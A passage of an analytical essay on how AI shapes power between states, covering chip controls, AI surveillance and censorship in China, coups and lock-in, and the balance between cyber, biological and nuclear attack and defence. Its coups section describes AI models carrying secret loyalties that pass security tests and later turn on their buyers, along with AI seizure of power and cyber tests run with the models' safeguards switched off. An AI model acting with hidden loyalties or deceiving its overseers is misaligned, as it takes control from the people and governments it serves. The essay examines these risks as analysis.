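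If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by catching and blocking the customers who distil their models. If the others are right, blocking them would achieve less, because Chinese engineers would still have their own methods and whatever Americans publish. Either way, distillation supports Davidson's view that it is hard to sell a technology and keep it to yourself. But nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps private. Distillation helps a follower stay close behind but does not by itself help it take the lead.

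### Chips

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are the closest real-world example of Davidson's alliance that outgrows its authoritarian rivals. They have not stopped Chinese companies from building models a few months behind the best. But China also needs chips to run its models, so test scores don't measure two of Sytsma's four gaps, those in use and in hardware.

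Smugglers also get around the controls. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Smuggling weakens the case for a lasting lead less than distillation does, because smugglers have to move every machine physically and a country needs enormous numbers of them to automate its whole economy.

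The controls could eventually work against the countries that impose them, because they give China a reason to make its own chips. Davidson expects China to benefit from what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has already worked out. The controls would then only have delayed China, and the value of that delay would depend on how fast AI improved before China caught up.

### AI that speeds up AI research

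The best evidence for a lasting lead comes from inside the American companies. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A second sign comes from OpenAI, which published figures on how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used these figures to calculate that the models' errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

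This makes the self-reinforcing research in Sytsma's model look much less speculative, but the gap grows only if AI helps the leader more than it helps the follower. Chinese researchers can use their own models and, where they can get access, American ones. If both sides speed up equally, the follower stays the same number of months behind, though each month contains more progress. At twice the old speed, Raschka's 93 days would equal about six months of progress at the old rate. That is a real advantage, but far smaller than the 50 years in Kokotajlo's example.

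The companies' private models could change this estimate. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research benefits from it without giving rivals anything to buy, study or distil. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. This is a small example of the secrecy that Davidson thinks a lasting lead would require, and it arose without any government plan to outgrow the world. Such secrecy also means that outsiders, including the Chinese government, have to judge the size of the American lead mainly from the models that American companies release.

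## Whether AI makes authoritarian rule more durable

A lead in AI matters more if the government that holds it can stay in power. If AI keeps authoritarian rulers in office, democracies and decentralised communities will have to deal with them, and with the successors they choose, for much longer than they might expect.

Insiders overthrow authoritarian rulers more often than popular uprisings do. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. But most of the quantitative evidence on AI concerns popular unrest, because researchers can count protests and police contracts but can rarely observe plots among insiders.

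### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

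Local police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, but hardly any more in the quarter before it. Something else, such as a local slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues examined unrest caused by weather. Weather affects whether people protest on a particular day, but it gives police no obvious separate reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Unrest caused by weather also led police to buy more facial recognition.

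The opposite effect, of AI on unrest, is harder to measure because places that expect unrest buy more AI. A simple comparison could therefore make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much a figure typically varies.

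| What rose by one standard deviation | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Unrest | Police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter |
| Unrest arising from the weather | Police bought 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations more |
| The AI that police already had | Protest-prone weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest |
| AI and surveillance cameras together | The weather had about half as much effect, or less |
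| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought | No clear change |

If well-run places simply had more AI and fewer protests, AI in hospitals (the last row) should also have predicted fewer protests. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. Police forces did not receive AI at random, and the estimated effect on unrest was only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the test. The counts of unrest also come from news reports, which censors might suppress in heavily watched places, but Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for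 China's stability.

Repression also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract in a restive area, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, the state paid for new products because it feared protest, and it gave companies data to train them on. Economists have usually expected autocracies to discourage inventors, who fear that the state will seize what they create.

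In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments then spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. A ruler who can't tell supporters from opponents has to keep everyone fairly content. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the ruler may find it easier to arrest them. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' fear that governments will neglect people they no longer need, though here the government has stopped needing people's goodwill rather than their work.

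### Selling surveillance abroad

Chinese companies sell similar systems to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robots, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such bias. Chinese aid did not explain China's bias. The refusal of some American companies to sell to such buyers did not explain it either, since a smaller bias existed before the first refusal in 2018.

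The timing of purchases suggests that autocracies and weak democracies buy Chinese surveillance AI to control unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, these countries were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it that year. They also tended to buy Chinese weapons, but not more of China's other advanced technology or more American surveillance AI. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

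It is less clear whether the purchases kept anyone in power. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest later held less free and fair elections, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline in elections may both have been parts of the same crackdown. One of the 21 countries that bought an above-average number of systems during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought fewer. If those six transitions were distributed at random among the 44 countries, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about one time in nine.

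Mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no clear decline in their elections. This is some evidence against convergence, because the same product may entrench an autocracy without weakening a democracy's institutions.

### What censors and rulers cannot see

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about this conversation, the message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's essay *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* accepts that surveillance has made it much harder for Chinese dissidents to organise anonymously.

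But Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, reports that people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Leaked documents show the same division of work in the censorship systems China exports, where AI flags suspicious traffic and analysts decide what to do about it. These analysts are part of a domestic security apparatus that cost China about 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, by a Taiwanese institute's estimate, which was more than its official military budget.

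Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that the more a state represses people, the worse its AI works. People who fear punishment do not write what they think, so AI trained on their posts has few examples of dissent to learn from. An earlier summary of the argument, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

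Yang tested this on censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese site Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Accuracy fell as earlier repression increased, and it fell most during political crises, when a government most needs accuracy. Training on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

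Authoritarian censors therefore benefit from free speech in other countries. Law advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly rather than in the coded slang they would use at home, so that censors learn less of it. He also notes that foreign posts cannot fully replace the missing data, because people write differently where they can speak freely.

More capable models probably weaken this part of the dilemma. A large language model can learn from large amounts of uncensored text, and a censor can describe what to look for instead of supplying thousands of examples. The model may also recognise a new pun from its context. However, even a more capable model does not reveal opinions that people never express. A loyal person and a frightened one may send the same messages praising the leader.

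Rulers can make worse mistakes than censors do. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can reinforce a ruler's false beliefs. Suppose he thinks a minority is disloyal. The police arrest more of its members, and AI trained on arrest records marks the whole group as dangerous. The police then watch the group more closely and make more arrests, which seem to confirm the ruler's belief. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the minority can protest, sue or talk to journalists. In an autocracy, officials may share the AI's bias, and anyone who doesn't has good reason to keep quiet.

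Farrell and colleagues support this with cases in which officials misled their superiors. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a new disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system, punished a doctor who warned about it and kept reporting that there were no new cases. Elsewhere, officials moved poor villagers into city flats to meet a target for reducing rural poverty.

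These cases involve bad data more than AI, and Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims". Yang's experiment is better evidence, but it tested whether AI recognises sensitive posts, not whether a ruler who relies on AI makes worse decisions. More capable AI might even have made the Wuhan outbreak harder for local officials to hide, if it had read hospital records directly. But officials could still have told doctors to record the disease as something else.

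A deluded ruler also endangers other countries. Farrell and colleagues think Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. AI that led rulers into similar mistakes could weaken a regime and still make it more likely to start a war.

Not knowing what the public thinks does not always make a ruler less secure, though. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, re-examine the older theory that repression endangers rulers by hiding discontent. They point out that when a regime is repressive enough, its opponents don't know how popular the ruler is either. People who would join a large protest may stay at home because they don't know that their neighbours would join too. If AI improved the ruler's knowledge of public opinion but nobody else's, he could become safer even if his knowledge was still far from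 perfect.

### The cost of false alarms

AI that searches for dissidents can only estimate how likely a person is to be one, so someone must set the threshold at which the police act. A low threshold leads the police to harass and anger many innocent people, while a high one makes them miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

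Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand people it flags is a threat. They argue that no amount of computing power can change this.

That is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. In a population of a million, cutting that rate from one innocent person in 100 to one in 100,000 would reduce false alarms from about 10,000 to about ten. The system may never become that accurate while people hide their views. But AI could investigate each of the 10,000 suspects in detail, which would take human detectives years. Some rulers also accept false alarms, as the authorities in Xinjiang did.

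Anastasopoulos and Lian are more persuasive about how people respond to the system. Citizens learn which words and movements attract attention and avoid them. Local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors, and companies exaggerate how well their products work. During the covid pandemic, China gave everyone a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

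In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the covid controls by holding up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no words to search for. The government lifted many of the controls on 7 December, then detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people rebel and then abruptly loosens it. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but the Communist Party stayed in power after changing one policy.

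AI's power comes partly from people's belief that it monitors everything. A regime that encourages this belief may lose goodwill. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which draws on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that people who learned more about digital control felt slightly more negative emotion and much less positive emotion.

AI surveillance faced a harsher test in Iran. The government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It survived because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot, not because of the cameras.

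### Soldiers that a ruler cannot bribe or frighten

A ruler who replaced his armed men with machines would no longer have to worry that they might refuse orders. But he would also lose his usual means of securing loyalty, which are money, promotion, prison and threats against families. *Algorithmic A-Legality* warns that threats may not work on AI. Harari makes a similar point in his 2024 book *Nexus*, where he writes that a government can jail a blogger who describes its war crimes but not a chatbot.

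Harari also compares AI to Sejanus, who commanded the guard of the Roman emperor Tiberius. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached him, and through it many of his decisions. A dictator who cannot check his AI's reports, like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, would be in the same position.

Rulers bribe and threaten their generals because generals have ambitions of their own. A ruler would not have to do either with machine soldiers that have no such ambitions. If developers can give the machines the goals the ruler wants beforehand, they will be more loyal than any general, but if developers can't, the ruler will have nothing to offer the machines when they disobey.

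### Coups with very few people

Coup plotters now need many people to help, some by seizing buildings and arresting ministers and others by standing aside. Any of them may refuse or warn the government. In August 1991, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power without such help. They describe three routes:

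- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys him personally, then ignore elections and courts.
- The head of an AI company, or a group of its engineers, could build a secret loyalty into the models. Military robots might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use their skill in hacking, strategy and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

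A dictator would welcome the first route, because most of the leaders in Svolik's count were removed by people who worked for them. The other two threaten him as much as they threaten any president. If he buys his AI abroad, he also has to worry that the supplier or its government has hidden instructions in it.

In a democracy, all three routes lead to the end of democratic rule. An elected leader who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would no longer have to persuade thousands of officers to break their oaths. A company could bring down the government without winning over any soldiers. Historically, rulers shared power mainly because they needed citizens' work and taxes, but plotters who controlled an automated economy would need neither.

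Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers make AI refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best models. They also suggest that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised product cannot take over the whole army. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so there is no record of how well these defences work.

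Democracies are better placed to adopt these defences, because they already have legislatures and courts that can demand inspections. A dictator would like inspectors to find secret loyalties to other people, but would be unlikely to let them remove his own control. Rivalry discourages both kinds of state from using the defences, because inspections take time and each outside expert who sees a military model might leak it. A government that fears its rival is about to deploy robot soldiers will be tempted to deploy its own before anyone has checked them.

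A decentralised regime has no single army or presidential office for plotters to capture. It would lose much of this protection if its towns all bought security robots from the same company, since a secret loyalty built into the robots could affect every town at once.

### Rule that outlives the ruler

Even a ruler who is safe from uprisings and coups eventually dies, and successors often change course. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and China began to open its economy within a few years of Mao's. Death has been one of the main obstacles to lock-in, where a political arrangement becomes so stable that it could last for centuries or longer.

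Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove this obstacle. They argue that it is technically feasible for an institution run by AGI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but not that this is likely or desirable.

The institution would first have to preserve its founders' goals. A written constitution does this poorly because later generations reinterpret the words. An AGI that understood the goals could explain how they apply to new situations, and digital storage could preserve the AGI almost perfectly. If each stored copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, and the institution restores the digit by majority vote among three copies, the vote fails only when at least two copies are corrupted between the same checks. The chance of that is about three in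 a trillion. More copies in distant places would reduce the risk further.

The institution would next have to act on those goals. AGI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers without ageing or retiring. If some began to drift from the goals, others could compare them with the stored original and reset them. The institution could also consult the original about unfamiliar problems, somewhat as if judges who disagreed could ask their country's founders.

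Finally, the institution would have to survive attempts to overthrow it, natural disasters and outside threats. Citizens could not strike or mutiny effectively if AGI did all the essential work. Natural disasters could destroy some of the machines, but not copies of the AGI spread across the planet or beyond it. If the institution had no rival on earth, the remaining outside threats would be a disaster too large to escape, an alien civilisation and, in the very distant future, the exhaustion of usable energy.

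All this depends on whether people can give AGI reliable goals. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the same system of copies and checks would preserve the error. A founder might also leave room for change, for example by having the institution lock in regular elections rather than a dictator's wishes.

The argument also depends on the regime having no equally strong rival. Foreign powers have often ended political systems that looked permanent from inside. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept order for two and a half centuries and tightly restricted contact with foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, and the shogunate fell 15 years later. A locked-in regime with powerful neighbours would face similar pressure. It might have to change how it governs to keep up, or it might lose a war because it had rejected a useful technology that conflicted with its goals. Neighbours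 can also shelter exiles and show the regime's people another way to live.

Rivals therefore limit lock-in, but they also give each other a reason to attempt it. A government that fears conquest may want to make its position permanent while it is ahead. It may also hand its defence to AI that future leaders cannot weaken, because a rival might corrupt or intimidate them. A democracy could do this out of fear of a dictatorship, and its voters would then lose control over how their country is defended.

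An authoritarian state and a democracy of similar strength could lock in their coexistence by dividing the world between them and using AGI to guard the border and enforce a ban on interference. This would protect each from conquest by the other, but it would also protect the authoritarian ruler from the foreign pressure, exiles' campaigns and outside broadcasts that might otherwise have helped his subjects remove him.

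## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance largely determines whether a regime that is secure at home can also feel safe beside its neighbours, and whether small communities can do without a protector, as Buterin hopes.

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states and finds a more complicated pattern. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage overall, though a small community may not survive even such a war.

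### When both sides try harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence can shift when both sides put in more effort, even if neither gains on the other, so a weapon need not always favour the same side. For example, half a wall along a border is of little use because an invader can go round it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. France had not extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

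Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D. Both search at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can use is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The table applies this to a program with ten flaws.

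| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as both sides putting in more effort. In this model, it helps attackers at first, then defenders once they can find most of the flaws.

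The last row matters most to a small community. If defenders have found only five of the ten flaws, an attacker with unlimited money can use the other five, but the money makes no difference once defenders have found all ten. The community does not have to find the flaws itself, because the defender in this model is everyone who wants the program repaired. A village clinic that uses the same software as a large bank benefits from the bank's repairs.

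Two of the model's assumptions, that nobody adds new flaws and that repairs take no time, favour the defender. A third, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, favours the attacker. If both sides used similar AI, they would probably find many of the same flaws.

Missiles do not follow this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 200 of 1,000 get past 1,000. The defender probably can't solve this by launching far more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones might be different, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender.

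Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology much alters the balance between attack and defence, citing the lack of a clear long-run trend in deaths from conflict. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that such deaths do not measure the balance. Death rates could stay level, for example, because frightened countries spend more on defence.

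### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI could break into a well-designed system by itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

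OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that used real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it solved none at the hardest level.

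The conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. For relations between states, the lack of a security team matters more than the missing safeguards, because a government with its own model could switch the safeguards off too.

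Defenders can use the same models, but less freely. David Chismon of the NCSC gives two reasons in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attack either works or fails, so an AI system can keep trying and learn from the results, while defence has no such clear measure of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad repair can be as disruptive as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it.

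Delays in repairing flaws are a serious problem for the hopeful half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If defenders found all ten flaws but had repaired only five when the attack came, a thorough attacker could still use the other five. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But every organisation that uses the software must then install the repairs.

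In September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, and officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Zero Energy suggests that the best models can now also get past better defences, at least when nobody is watching.

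### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders who get a new model before attackers do can fix flaws that attackers have not yet found. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that advantage was small, early access would have helped defenders less than one might assume from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model.

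On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a lead of about two months, though the safeguards may have extended it over attackers who used the public version.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which Axios describes in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In tests, the model for approved defenders responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. Such programmes let a company choose who counts as a defender. An American company would be unlikely to approve the Chinese army, and an online community that no government recognises might struggle to qualify.

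Open-weight models limit how long any head start can last. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trail the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and users could remove its safeguards once it was public. The institute warns that recent jumps by closed models make such predictions uncertain.

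A developer can also leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

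This is modest evidence that a developer can limit misuse without a central authority controlling every copy. Moonshot accepted a lower score in a competitive market, and the limit was already in the model when people downloaded it. But others could teach the model what Moonshot left out, and general programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining ability. The method also requires every leading open-weight developer to make the same choice, since attackers can use whichever model has the fewest limits.

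### Biology

A biological attack could give a small group power out of proportion to its size. The best experiment on whether AI makes such an attack easier found little effect, but it tested models from mid-2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks like those involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters.

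Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks and generally got further before failing. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

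AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Together the two experiments suggest that practical laboratory skill was still an obstacle in 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experiments do not show how large that obstacle is now. It was always smaller for states and well-funded groups, which can hire trained biologists.

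These experiments also measure only how much AI helps a possible attacker. AI could help defenders detect outbreaks and design vaccines faster, but a vaccine would still have to pass safety tests and reach millions of people while the disease spreads.

### Nuclear retaliation

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) agrees with Fearon that AGI would not remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, because its weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

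Aschenbrenner thinks AI could overturn both premises, and Amodei doubts the first. Simple arithmetic supports Weisiger when a country has many hidden weapons. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy them all only about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per launcher, it would still succeed only about 37% of the time. But the chances are not independent if one new kind of sensor reveals every launcher. Small arsenals are also more exposed. Britain relies on submarines that take turns on patrol, so an enemy might need to find only one or two at sea.

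Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example also supports Weisiger if both sides build equally, because more missiles then get through. Here an advantage for attack helps to keep the peace, since these are the missiles that would retaliate. The result changes if one country's economy lets it build far more than its rival. With five interceptors for every missile, each with an independent 80% chance of success, only about one missile in 3,000 would get through, though far more would if decoys fooled all five interceptors. Nuclear deterrence is therefore safer if no country gains an overwhelming economic lead.

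Weisiger thinks that isolating critical computers from outside networks would limit even an AGI's cyberattacks. That is probably right in general, but the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. A nuclear power would need to consider risks from its suppliers and staff as well as from its network connections.

Most countries and all small communities lack nuclear weapons, so they need other ways to deter an invasion. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that don't, but also to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets. A small country could therefore make itself hard to invade if it had good AI and could keep replacing what it lost. A town that could not replace its first set of drones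 would struggle to defend itself within weeks.

### The vulnerable world

Someone could still discover a weapon that is cheap, devastating and almost impossible to defend against. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed all the materials. Even if almost everyone had behaved well, a few people would have destroyed cities.

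Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states cannot reliably stop every individual from preparing a terrible crime, and nobody can reliably stop states from harming one another. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

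If individuals could get a weapon capable of destroying a city, persuasion and punishment would not be enough to prevent its use, because some people would use it whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The general remedy is policing that stops them before they act. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would put a camera and microphone round everyone's neck and use AI to watch for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

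Domestic surveillance would not stop a state from using such a weapon, so Bostrom adds global governance strong enough to restrain states. That governance would also have to make every country police its own people, since one unwatched territory could endanger everyone. He compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The comparison would also apply to a decentralised regime, whose design largely rules out such policing.

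In his reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson points out that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming more able to do harm. He also thinks extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. That is a good objection to building the Panopticon now. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument about timing, because a single discovery could break the trend, and a surveillance system would take years to build.

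Decentralists reply that resilience works better than control. Buterin's defensive accelerationism would reduce the damage an attacker could do, and in a society with many separate suppliers and networks, no single failure would bring down everything. Bostrom also wants protective inventions to come before dangerous ones, and warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure". But he doubts that this approach would work against a weapon that keeps its advantage over every defence. If towns have separate water systems, an accident in one doesn't affect the others, but an infectious disease can spread between towns however they are governed.

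Narrower controls might sometimes be enough. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Only the companies and their customers would then need oversight. This is a much smaller concession for a decentralised regime than the Panopticon, but it works only while the danger depends on something that few people can supply.

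Bostrom recognises that the Panopticon could help despots prevent rebellion. As safeguards, he imagines blurring people's bodies, hiding their identities unless investigators need them, and monitoring the officers who watch. But the same equipment could serve a system like Xinjiang's, and a government that installed it to stop mass murderers could later use it against protesters. Bostrom adds that if a few cities had already been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

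### What each regime should hope for

Of the three kinds of regime, an authoritarian state loses least if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, because it already accepts much of the surveillance he describes and could present its methods as a duty to the world. It should fear cheap cyberattacks more, because they threaten the central digital systems through which it governs. Strong defence would protect it from foreign sabotage but make its neighbours harder to conquer. Secure nuclear retaliation would also protect it from foreign attack, however it treated its own people.

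Effective defence is valuable to a democracy partly because, as Buterin argues, it gives governments less reason to coerce people. Hostile states are already behind three-quarters of cyber attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A cheap biological weapon would hurt democracies badly because they would have to either accept a danger to millions or give up the privacy that protects opposition and a free press. A secure ability to retaliate helps democracies that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf.

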